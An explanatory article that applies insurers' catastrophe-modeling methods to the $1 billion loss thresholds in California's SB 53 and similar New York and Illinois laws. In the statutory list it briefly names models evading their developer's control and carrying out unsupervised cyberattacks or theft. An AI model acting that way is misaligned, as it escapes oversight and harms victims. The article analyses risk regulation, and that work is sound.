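# Estimating in advance whether an AI failure could cause losses above a legal dollar threshold

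## Which AI laws set a dollar threshold, and what must be judged in advance?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and all three laws define a catastrophe partly as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The companies that build the models must assess the risk of such an incident before it happens, usually before or at release. Insurers have made similar estimates for decades. They work out how likely a hurricane, an earthquake or a terrorist attack is to cost more than a given sum in a given year, and they use the results to set prices and reserves. Whether their methods can do the same for AI depends first on what the laws require developers to judge, which involves much more than the $1 billion figure.

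A developer can test whether a new model finds flaws in software, or whether it can carry out an attack from the first probe to the theft of data without human help. To estimate whether the model could cause a billion-dollar loss, the developer must also predict who will get hold of it, what they will attack, how far the damage will spread, how soon somebody will stop it, and whose costs will count toward the total. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The later steps toward a dollar figure are still guesswork, which leaves lawmakers with what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early they may entrench bad policy, but if they wait they may leave people exposed to serious harm. California chose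 to make developers produce evidence, so its lawmakers were counting on these assessments to inform later rules as well as present ones.

### California's definition, clause by clause

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the category as an attempt to identify the few models that could pose unusually serious risks, and warns that the boundary is hard to draw. Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, since a model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations may be able to cause serious damage and one trained with far more may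 not.

California's SB 53 sets its dollar threshold in its definition of "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. It defines the term as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or release of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage and loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list. Anyone applying the definition has to judge each of these conditions separately.

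The statute refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" but defines neither adjective. In negligence law, "foreseeable" generally concerns whether a careful person would have expected harm of that kind. "Material" has to serve as a probability threshold, since it must screen out trivial risks, but the statute gives no number. A developer that put the chance of a billion-dollar theft at one in a thousand could call the risk immaterial. A regulator could look at the same number and disagree, and the text would not settle the argument.

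A model can **"materially contribute"** to a loss without being the only cause, or even the main one. A large cyberattack may also depend on badly written software and a careless victim. To judge the model's contribution, a developer would compare how likely and how damaging the attack would be with the model and without it. Researchers call the difference uplift. The statute neither requires this comparison nor sets a minimum for uplift. On the plain wording, the whole loss counts, not just the model's share. If an attack would have done $900 million of damage anyway and a model's help brings it to $1.1 billion, the total exceeds the threshold, and the remaining dispute is whether $200 million is a material contribution.

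SB 53 also does not define **"a single incident"**. The July 2025 version of the bill used the broader phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). If an AI agent committed 40,000 frauds at $30,000 each, the $1.2 billion taken would plainly come from a scheme, but it is doubtful that the frauds would count as one incident. The same doubt arises if an agent uses one software flaw to break into 500 companies over a month.

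**The listed conduct.** The statute covers three failure modes, a failure mode being a specific way in which a model, or its use, leads to harm:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
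- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Two kinds of large loss fall outside this list. The first is from a cyberattack that a human hacker directs step by step with a model's help. The July draft covered such attacks because it included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted text covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. The second is from an accident, which many people would think of first on hearing the words "AI failure". For example, an AI coding tool could write a faulty update that knocks out computers at airlines and banks around the world. Even if the losses reached $10 billion, the event would not, on an ordinary reading, be a catastrophe under SB 53, because nobody built a weapon or attacked anyone and the model did not escape anyone's control.

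The definition excludes risk from information that anyone can already find, in much the same form, in a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A separate section excludes any fall in the value of equity, so if a company's shares lose $20 billion after a hack, that loss does not count toward the total.

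### Does lost business income count?

The July draft measured "damage to rights in money or property". The enacted law measures damage to or loss of "property", which it defines as "tangible or intangible". The change matters most for lost business income, which can easily be the largest cost when computer systems go down for days.

The enacted text drops the word "money", which suggests a narrower reading than the draft's. Under the draft, a firm that could not trade for a week might have argued that the attack had damaged its rights in money. Under the enacted text, it has to argue that the lost income was itself property. That is hard for sales that customers had not yet agreed to, but easier for income already under contract, since a contractual right is a familiar kind of intangible property. Money stolen from an account is a simpler case, because theft is on the list of conduct and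 the money is property by any usual reading. Destroyed data and code probably also count as intangible property.

On the other hand, the act's exclusion of falls in share value suggests that "property" could otherwise include purely financial losses, and the act does not exclude lost income. It also directs courts to construe it liberally. But the exclusion is weaker evidence than it first seems, because a share is something a person owns, while a business only hopes for next week's sales. The drafting record doesn't help much either. A second analysis under the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of September 11, lists the share-value exclusion among the concessions to the bill's opponents, alongside a general "narrowing and refining" of definitions, but the list gives no reason for the new property wording.

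Under SB 53, lost income probably counts only if a business already had a right to it. Until a court rules on this, anyone estimating a loss would do well to calculate two totals, one with lost income and one without.

### New York, Illinois and two other bills

Newsom's signing statement called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and two states have since used it as one. New York had already passed a frontier AI law, and in March 2026 it rewrote that law to match California's more closely. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same billion-dollar threshold, single-incident requirement, definition of property and exclusion of equity. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments also introduced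 a revenue test of $500 million a year to determine which developers carry the heavier duties, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and moved enforcement to January 2027.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again copies the definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it "virtually identical" to the other two. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Similar bills exist in Michigan and Massachusetts, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts them among the signs of an emerging consensus.

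John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That view makes the loose definition of a "material" risk easier to defend, because a vague word does limited harm when its main consequence is that a company has to write about the risk. The same vagueness would do far more harm in a law that used the word to decide whether to ban a model or protect its maker from lawsuits. Two other bills would have used a dollar figure in those ways.

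SB 1047, California's first attempt, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Its threshold was $500 million of damage for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes by models acting with limited human oversight. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but objected to a solution that was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Under SB 1047, a loss estimate could have determined whether a developer could release a model, whereas SB 53 requires disclosure and sets a threshold twice as high.

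Under Illinois's SB 3444, crossing the threshold could protect a developer from liability. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions could still face ordinary lawsuits over $999 million of damage but not over $1 billion, so in court it would want the higher count and its victims the lower one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows the bill in a Senate committee at the end of March 2026, with an April 24 deadline to advance. SB 315, which Illinois enacted,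 contains no such shield and provides that its duties relieve nobody of obligations under other laws.

| Law or bill | Money threshold | Casualty threshold | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties | Whether a developer may release a model |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 100 people | Disclosure and incident reports |
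| SB 53, RAISE as amended, SB 315 | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, from one incident | More than 50 people | Disclosure and incident reports; in Illinois also audits |
| SB 3444, Illinois (in committee, March 2026) | At least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property" | 100 or more people | Whether victims can hold a developer liable |

### Who has to judge, and when

Under all three laws, "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must assess catastrophic risk themselves. Each must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use one extensively in-house. Smaller frontier developers publish a basic report on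 each model, without a risk assessment.

A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For models it uses internally, it must send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the emergency management agency in Illinois, and a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. That department also supervises the state's insurance companies, so it employs people who review loss estimates. Most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later. During that year, developers must summarize assessments made under a framework that the law does not yet require them to have.

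None of the three laws requires a dollar estimate. They direct developers to assess capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which a company can do through tests and reasoning without estimating a sum. California's July draft would have required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, and to explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The committee also proposed independent audits from 2030. The final law included none of these three provisions. The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the act and the quality of its internal controls, so a developer could pass even if the auditor disagreed with its assessment of the risk.

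The penalties also give developers no strong reason to estimate precisely. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Much therefore depends on what counts as a reasonable estimate of such a loss, and the laws give no example of one.

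The dollar threshold also matters after an event. All three laws require a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident", and one kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred. If nobody has died, the developer may have to decide within days whether property damage will exceed a billion dollars, long before the full losses are known.

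### One attack, three totals

People who work with disasters use at least three totals for the same event. Property damage is the harm to property as the law defines it, and it is the only one of the three that the statutes use. Economic loss is the whole cost to society, and insured loss is the part that insurers pay.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent acting without human supervision breaks into a cloud computing company and wipes its customers' data. Replacing the data and damaged equipment costs $600 million. The customers lose $1.5 billion in sales while their systems are down, and hospitals, suppliers and emergency services that depended on them lose another $300 million. The total economic loss is $2.4 billion, but insurers pay only $400 million of it because many victims were uninsured and the rest had deductibles and limits. The cloud company's market value also falls by $5 billion,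 but no statute counts that decline.

Whether this incident is a catastrophe under SB 53 depends on what counts as "property". On the narrow reading, the total is $600 million, which is below the law's $1 billion threshold. If lost sales count as intangible property, the total is $2.1 billion, more than twice the threshold. Journalists would probably put the $2.4 billion figure in a headline, and an insurer's records would show $400 million.

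### A sum with no probability and no period

The example so far covers only severity, the size of a loss once it happens. An estimate also needs frequency, which is how often such events occur. Suppose that attacks like this one happen once in ten years on average, and that one in twenty causes more than $1 billion of property damage in the narrow sense. The chance of crossing the threshold is then about 0.5% a year. If property damage also includes lost sales, perhaps one attack in four crosses the threshold, and the chance rises to about 2.5% a year, five times as high.

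An average annual loss cannot replace the two separate numbers. A model that enables a hundred frauds a year at $1 million each causes $100 million of loss in a typical year. A model with a 5% chance each year of enabling a single $2 billion theft causes the same annual loss on average. None of the frauds comes near the threshold, but the theft would exceed it.

An insurer would describe a risk like this with a sum, a probability and a period, such as "a 1% chance, in any one year, of a loss above $1 billion". The three state laws give the sum but use the word "material" in place of a probability and a period. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk or the $1 billion threshold, whose real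 value inflation will slowly reduce.

The missing time period can change the answer. If a model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a billion-dollar incident, many people would call its risk over one year immaterial. If that model, or successors with the same risk, stay in use for ten years, the chance rises to about 1%. Across ten developers that each have such a model, with independent risks, the chance of at least one billion-dollar incident over those ten years is about 9.5%. The statutory definition covers a single developer's conduct with a frontier model, so each of the ten could report in good faith that its own risk was small. None of the three laws requires anyone to assess their combined risk.

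## How do insurers estimate the chance that a loss exceeds a given sum?

The three state laws set a sum of money but no probability or period. Insurers use a catastrophe model, a computer simulation of thousands of possible years of disasters, to estimate the probability that a loss will exceed a given sum within a year. The estimate is the share of simulated years in which such a loss occurs. Most insurers adopted this method only after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992 and cost them far more than any earlier hurricane.

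### Why past claims misled insurers

Underwriters used to stick a pin in a map for every building they insured, so that no single fire or windstorm could destroy too many of them. According to Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for the modeling firm AIR Worldwide, the practice had mostly ended by the 1960s and 1970s because it was slow and big disasters had been rare. Many companies estimated future losses from their own past claims instead. Meanwhile, the population density of the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, often had even less information. Jayant Khadilkar, who worked at AIR in 1992, says in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that they relied largely on market share, comparing a client's premiums with the whole industry's.

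Karen Clark, who founded AIR in 1987, explained a year earlier in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* why insurers can't rely on past losses alone. Catastrophes are rare, so loss records are short, and people put up new buildings in the areas at risk between one catastrophe and the next. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused $364 million of losses, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates for a repeat in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion, more than six times the inflation-adjusted figure.

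The costliest hurricane for insurers before Andrew was Hugo in 1989, at $4 billion. Shortly after Andrew made landfall, Clark's firm ran the storm through its model and faxed the result, $13 billion, to about 30 clients. In Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022), Clark recalls that one client bet her five pounds that the industry's loss would not exceed $6 billion. The final insured loss was about $15.5 billion. At least 11 insurers became insolvent. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) also gives an industry count of at least 16 over two years.

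Accounts differ on whether AIR offered the $13 billion as a minimum or a maximum, but either way it was much closer to the actual loss than the client's bet. AIR already knew where the storm had landed and how strong it was when it made the estimate, so the result tested only the part of its model that calculates the loss from a known storm. It did not test AIR's estimate of how often such storms occur, which a single storm could not have settled anyway. A developer assessing an AI model before release needs to estimate both how likely a failure is and how large the resulting loss would be.

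Estimates for even the first part vary widely. Modelers have since estimated what Andrew would cost if it followed the same track through today's Florida, where the population has grown from 13.6 million to more than 23 million. *Viewpoint* reports that Clark's present firm puts the insured loss at about $70 billion, while two of its competitors, RMS and Verisk, put it at about $100 billion.

### How a catastrophe model works

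Clark says in Johnson's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017) that the basic structure of these models has not changed much. Her 1986 hurricane model is therefore still a good way to learn it. Modelers usually call its five components the event catalogue, the hazard, the exposed property, the vulnerability and the policy terms.

The event catalogue is a long list of simulated disasters. Clark built hers from official records of the 113 hurricanes that made landfall in the United States between 1900 and 1985. No hurricane came ashore in 26 of those 86 years, and more than four did in one year. She fitted a standard probability distribution to the yearly counts. For each simulated year, the computer drew a number of storms from that distribution, then drew a landfall point for each storm. Clark did not want to treat stretches of coast with no recorded hurricanes as perfectly safe,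 so she averaged each stretch's figures with its neighbors'. Finally, the computer drew each storm's central pressure, the radius of its strongest winds, its forward speed and its direction.

Catastrophe modeling has relied on expert judgment as well as historical records from the start. Clark had meteorologists set upper and lower limits for the storm variables, and she described those limits as "somewhat subjectively" determined. Relying on their judgment was tolerable because they had 86 years of measurements and a good understanding of how hurricanes work.

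The hazard component calculates how strong the storm is at each place it reaches. For every postal code in the storm's path, Clark's model computed a wind speed that fell with distance from the strongest winds and with time since landfall. The exposed-property component records the insured property in each place and its value. The vulnerability component estimates damage from the wind speed, using engineering studies of how buildings behave in different winds and adjusting for their age and construction.

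Suppose a postal code contains $400 million of insured property, and the wind would destroy 10% of the value of a typical building. If most of the local houses are older wooden ones that suffer one and a half times the typical damage, the loss is $60 million. The last component applies the policy terms to calculate how much of that the insurers pay. If deductibles come to $15 million and policy limits exclude another $5 million, the insured loss is $40 million.

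The computer adds up the losses for each storm, then repeats the procedure for a new year. Clark simulated 2,000 years. For a hypothetical company with about $7.2 billion of insured property, the average loss was $9 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the loss exceeded $118 million. In most years the loss was far below the average, and a high proportion of years had none.

Verisk, which now owns AIR, describes how software turns a catalogue of 10,000 simulated years into probabilities. The software ranks the years from the largest loss to the smallest and divides each rank by 10,000 to get each loss's exceedance probability. The 40th largest loss therefore has an exceedance probability of 0.4% a year. Modelers call it the 250-year loss because its return period, one divided by 0.4%, is 250 years.

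A loss with a 100-year return period has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, whatever happened the year before, and a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a century. It is easy to mistake the return period for a schedule. Clark notes in Carrier Management that another common error is to call the 100-year loss the "100-year event". The probability describes the size of an insurer's loss, not the storm that causes it. A storm that is extremely rare for the coast as a whole may miss a company's buildings, while a more ordinary one may hit them directly. The same storm can therefore be a 20-year loss for one insurer and a 500-year loss for another.

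### The formula behind the curve

A full simulation is unnecessary when a modeler already has a short list of events and a rate for each. Let r(x) be the average number of events per year that cost more than x. If these events arrive at random, independently of each other and at a constant rate, then:

P(largest loss in a year exceeds x) = 1 − exp(−r(x))

The formula comes from dividing the year into n equal slices, each with a chance of r(x)/n of containing an event that costs more than x. The chance that no slice contains such an event is (1 − r(x)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−r(x)) as the slices get shorter. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives the chance of at least one such event in the year.

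The probability of at least one event in a year is almost the same as the annual rate when events are rare, but well below it when they are frequent. The documentation for the actuarial software aggregate uses the example of an event that happens 12 times a year on average. The chance of at least one in a year is just under 100%, not 1,200%, because the chance of a year without any is about six in a million.

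The formula assumes that events don't cluster. If a newly released model lets many criminals carry out the same attack within a month, one year may contain ten large losses and the next nine years none. For a given average rate, clustering lowers the chance that a year contains at least one loss above x and raises the chance that it contains several. Clark allowed for some clustering of hurricanes by using a more spread-out distribution for the yearly count. The correction is usually small for events expected once in several hundred years, but it can be large for the more frequent losses on a list of AI events.

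### One incident or a whole year

Plotting the formula's result for every value of x gives the occurrence exceedance-probability curve, which shows the chance that the largest single loss in a year exceeds x. The aggregate exceedance-probability curve shows the chance that the year's total losses exceed x. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, call the two curves "commonly confused" and show the difference with four simulated years. One year has losses of 500 and 300, which total 800. No single loss in the four years exceeds 600, and only that year's total does, so the chance of exceeding 600 is zero on the occurrence curve and one in four on the aggregate curve.

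The thresholds in the state laws apply to losses from a "single incident", so the occurrence curve is the right one to use. The aggregate curve would overstate the risk, sometimes greatly. The 40,000 frauds in the earlier example caused $1.2 billion in losses. If an agent committed that many every year, the chance that total annual losses exceed $1 billion would be close to 100%, but the occurrence curve would hardly change if each fraud was a separate incident.

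Somebody has to decide what counts as one event before drawing either curve. If a court treated the 40,000 frauds as a single incident, the modeler would have to enter them in the catalogue as one $1.2 billion event, and the occurrence curve would jump too. Insurance contracts often have aggregation clauses, which define when several losses count as one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers who cover AI specify in these clauses what links one loss to another, such as a common cause. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a careful modeler would draw the curve twice, once for each plausible meaning of "incident".

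### Four invented events

Suppose a developer has identified four events that its model could cause without human supervision. The losses and rates below are invented, and the losses include only property damage, counted under the law's rules. The two columns on the right come from applying the formula to each event together with all the larger ones.

| Event | Loss | Rate per year | Average annual loss | Annual chance of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
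|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a payments company | $200 million | 0.05 | $10.0 million | 6.03% | 17 years |
| Destruction of data at a mid-sized cloud company | $800 million | 0.01 | $8.0 million | 1.21% | 82 years |
| Destruction of data at a large cloud company | $2.5 billion | 0.002 | $5.0 million | 0.22% | 455 years |
| Self-spreading attack through widely used software | $12 billion | 0.0002 | $2.4 million | 0.02% | 5,000 years |
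| All four | | 0.0622 | $25.4 million | | |

Only the last two events cost more than $1 billion. Their combined rate is 0.0022 a year, so the chance of crossing the legal threshold is 1 − exp(−0.0022), or about 0.22% a year. The aggregate curve gives 0.226%, because two $800 million events, or one of them and two thefts, could occur in the same year. The curves nearly coincide here because the events are rare. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) proves that they converge as the chance of two or more events in a year approaches zero.

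The average annual loss is the sum of each listed event's loss multiplied by its rate. Insurers use it to set premiums, since a company that collected this amount every year would break even in the long run. It does not depend on how any particular year turned out. Verisk estimates average insured losses worldwide at $171 billion a year. Growth in property values raised the estimate by $19 billion, even after a year in which no hurricane made landfall in the United States (Howard, *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*, 2026).

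The average annual loss can be misleading, though, when the question is whether a loss will exceed a legal threshold. In the example, 71% of the average comes from events that cost less than $1 billion. If the developer added a safeguard that stopped every theft from a payments company, those companies would benefit and the developer's average annual loss would fall by 39%, but the chance of crossing the threshold would stay at 0.22%.

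### The return period decides the answer

Many insurers would summarize the same table with a probable maximum loss (PML), which in its modern sense is the loss at a chosen return period. A 1-in-250-year PML corresponds to an annual chance of 0.4%, so it is the largest loss in the table with at least that chance. The $800 million event has a chance of 1.21% and the $2.5 billion event only 0.22%, so the 250-year PML is $800 million. A 1-in-1,000-year PML corresponds to 0.1%, and by the same reasoning it is $2.5 billion.

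So the developer could truthfully report a probable maximum loss below the $1 billion threshold or one well above it, using the same events and rates. The estimate crosses the threshold at a return period of 455 years. Homer and Li report that AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, asks for the 100-year loss from wind and the 250-year loss from earthquakes. The European Union's capital rules for insurers use 200 years. All of these would give $800 million. Earthquake engineers commonly use 475 years, which would give $2.5 billion. Nobody chose these periods with AI laws in mind, and a developer free to pick among them could decide whether its estimate exceeds the threshold.

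For a law with a fixed sum, it makes more sense to start from that sum, here $1 billion, and use the curve to find the chance of exceeding it. This estimate doesn't require choosing a return period. Someone still has to decide whether 0.22% a year is "material", but readers can see and dispute that decision, whereas with a PML it is hidden in the choice of return period.

The table also gives each event only one possible cost, which is unrealistic. Suppose the attack on the mid-sized cloud company has a 75% chance of costing $700 million and a 25% chance of costing $1.1 billion. Its average cost is still $800 million, and the average annual loss for the list does not change. But the rate of losses above $1 billion more than doubles, from 0.0022 to 0.0047, and the 250-year PML rises from $800 million to $1.1 billion. For this reason, RMS's event tables include a spread around each event's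 average loss. The spread can matter more than an event's best estimate when that estimate is just below a legal threshold.

A state agency that received a PML from each developer also couldn't simply add them to get a combined PML. In one of Verisk's examples, a company has some property in Florida and some in Texas and Louisiana. The 100-year losses for the two zones add up to $981 million, but the 100-year loss for the whole company is only $902 million, because the zones seldom have their worst years together. The sum can also be too low. At a return period of 20 years, the company's combined loss is $126.0 million, slightly more than the sum of $124.5 million. The correct method is to add the losses within each simulated year and then rank the years. An agency could do that only if all the developers simulated the same years, with the same attackers and the same cloud companies in them.

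### What the PML leaves out

A PML gives one point on the curve and no information about larger losses. If the fourth event in the table cost $120 billion instead of $12 billion, the 250-year PML would still be $800 million, the 1,000-year PML would still be $2.5 billion, and the chance of exceeding $1 billion would still be 0.22%.

Tail value at risk, the average loss in the years at or beyond a chosen point, is a partial remedy. The worst 40 years out of 10,000 are those at or beyond the 250-year loss. On average, two of them contain the $12 billion event, 20 have the $2.5 billion event as their largest loss, and the other 18 have the $800 million event. The largest losses in the 40 years average about $2.2 billion, nearly three times the 250-year PML. If the $12 billion event is replaced with the $120 billion event, the average rises to $7.6 billion.

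Tail value at risk is also better for combining several developers' losses, because the figure for their total losses can never exceed the sum of their separate figures. An agency that added up the separate figures would therefore get an upper limit on the combined one, as long as every developer used the same return period and counted losses in the same way.

However, it depends heavily on the events that modelers know least about. In the original table, more than a quarter of the $2.2 billion comes from an event with a rate of one in 5,000 years. A simulation of 2,000 years, as long as Clark's, would contain no such event about two times out of three. Computers can now simulate as many years as anyone wants, but a longer simulation can't show whether the rate should have been one in 5,000 or one in 500. Where losses have a fat tail, with rare and very large events making up much of the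 total, uncertainty about that rate can matter more than the rest of the calculation.

Both measures show how far past $1 billion a loss might go, but neither replaces the exceedance probability for a law with a fixed threshold. The possible size of a loss could reasonably affect how large a probability a regulator would tolerate, even though the state laws treat losses of $1.1 billion and $120 billion alike.

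### When the sprinklers work and when they fail

Probable maximum loss is now a point on a curve, but fire underwriters in the early 1900s used the term for the largest loss that a single fire was likely to cause in a building if the critical protection systems worked. They used maximum foreseeable loss for the largest loss likely if those systems failed. In an example from the *aggregate* documentation, a fire in a large office building might destroy four to six floors if the protections worked, but could burn everything within the four walls if they failed.

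In this older sense, both figures describe a scenario and have no annual probability. They also depend on which protections fail. In a guide for companies that buy property insurance, Korn defines the normal loss expectancy as the loss when all protections work, and the PML as the loss when one sprinkler system is impaired. For the maximum foreseeable loss, he assumes that the sprinklers don't work and the fire department never arrives, but he excludes a plane landing on the building.

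McGuinness spent four years collecting definitions of PML from more than a hundred underwriters and executives for *Is “Probable Maximum Loss” (PML) a Useful Concept?*, published in 1969. No two definitions fully agreed. He thought this vagueness had already hurt several insurers in large fires of the 1960s, and proposed that every PML should come with a stated probability. But his probability was a share of fires. For example, a PML could be the loss that 95% of fires in similar buildings would not exceed. This left out how often fires start, which an annual exceedance probability has to include.

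Earthquake engineers ran into the same confusion over the term "probable maximum loss" (PML). IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material, describes an older method in which engineers picked the fault that could shake a building hardest, assumed an earthquake of a given size there, and estimated a loss that nine out of ten similar buildings would not exceed. This worked well enough for comparing two buildings on the same street, but it could mislead when comparing buildings in different cities. A building in Memphis might have the same PML as one in San Francisco, where earthquakes are much more common. A 1999 engineering standard advised against using the term at all and offered separate names for the loss in a chosen earthquake and the loss with a stated chance of being exceeded.

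AI laws can cause the same confusion. SB 53 and its counterparts require frameworks to cover capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and "could" can be read as referring to the loss in a scenario, regardless of how likely the scenario is. A developer can describe an attack that would cost $2 billion and conclude that its model could carry it out, without saying whether to expect such an attack once in ten years or once in ten thousand. A weak model and a strong one might have the same scenario loss, like the buildings in Memphis and San Francisco.

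The word "material" in the definition of catastrophic risk fits the probability sense, and SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" is close to it, because whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on how likely the harm is. The definition also includes the word "foreseeable," which fire underwriters use in a different sense. Their maximum foreseeable loss assumes that nearly everything goes wrong at once, which may be far worse than the harm that counts as foreseeable in negligence law. Because the definition requires a risk to be both foreseeable and material, an estimate seems to need both a plausible scenario and a probability.

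The fire underwriters' distinction is still useful for safeguards. A developer may train its model to refuse requests for help with attacks, filter the model's answers and watch for suspicious accounts. Its loss estimate with all of these working is like a fire PML, and its estimate after somebody has got around them is like a maximum foreseeable loss. The laws require developers to explain how they reduce catastrophic risk, but not to say which of these two states their assessments assume. A developer could easily report the milder one without noticing that it had made a choice. Reporting both would show how much depends on the safeguards, and the chance that they fail would then have to go into the event rates. (Federal rules for space launches use yet another variant, "maximum probable loss", to decide how much insurance a launch company must carry.)

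### What each component would need for AI

Of the five components, the event catalogue would be the hardest to build for AI. Clark had 113 landfalls to work from. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says that there are too few historical losses from AI catastrophes to estimate directly how strongly extreme losses occur together, and that the only option is to use data from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates. Those events are reasonable evidence of how far a failure spreads. They are much less useful for estimating how often a model will attack someone without supervision, because outages and faulty updates are mostly accidents, which SB 53 does not count.

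The catalogue would also go out of date quickly. Clark could assume that the probabilities of storm strength and landfall stayed stable. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or about eightfold in a year. Attack rates need not rise at the same speed, but a rate estimated in January might be badly wrong by December. The modeler would have to date each catalogue and update it whenever a model's abilities or safeguards changed. To measure uplift, the modeler would also need a second catalogue of what attackers could do without the model.

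*AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by CyberCube, which models cyberattacks, describes a cyber event as a chain from the attacker and its techniques, through a single point of failure that many companies share, to the impact and the loss. This could be a useful format for the entries in a catalogue, though someone still has to estimate how often each chain would occur.

The hazard component would have to describe how far an attack spreads and how long it lasts, instead of wind speed. That requires knowing how many organizations run the vulnerable software, how quickly the attack moves between them, and how long it takes to contain. Meteorologists can measure how wind weakens with distance from a storm, but an attacker can choose the most valuable target first, and defenders can disconnect that target partway through the attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes the same basic structure as an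 insurer's model, with events arriving at random and a loss attached to each. It treats the distribution of losses from a single event as essential, so even a perfect estimate of attack frequency would not be enough.

The gap in exposure data looks easier to close. Clark recalled that before Hurricane Andrew "people weren't tabulating property values", and insurers now know similarly little about who depends on which AI system. Much of this information already exists in contracts and billing records, so collecting it depends mainly on who will share it with whom. Trout and colleagues find that most of insurers' AI exposure comes from ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, and that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. They want insurers to track this exposure across all their policies. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting*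 similarly urges modelers to account for shared computing, cloud and model providers, since a failure at one of them could hit many insured companies at once.

The vulnerability component would convert an outage or a loss of data into a sum of money. Evidence from ordinary accidents should apply well here, because rebuilding a wiped database costs roughly as much after an attack by an AI agent as after a technician's mistake, provided that the backups survived. A modeler would need to know how many companies keep backups out of an attacker's reach, how long they take to restore them, and what they lose in the meantime, just as Clark needed to know the age and construction of houses.

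The last component is policy terms, which are somewhat unsettled for insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions, and classifies cover for each combination as explicit, unclear, excluded or without any public position. Someone estimating a loss for SB 53 could replace most of these terms with the statute's own rules. Even with better data for the other four components, it would remain unclear whether those rules count lost sales.

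## Why do rare, very large losses make the estimate so uncertain?

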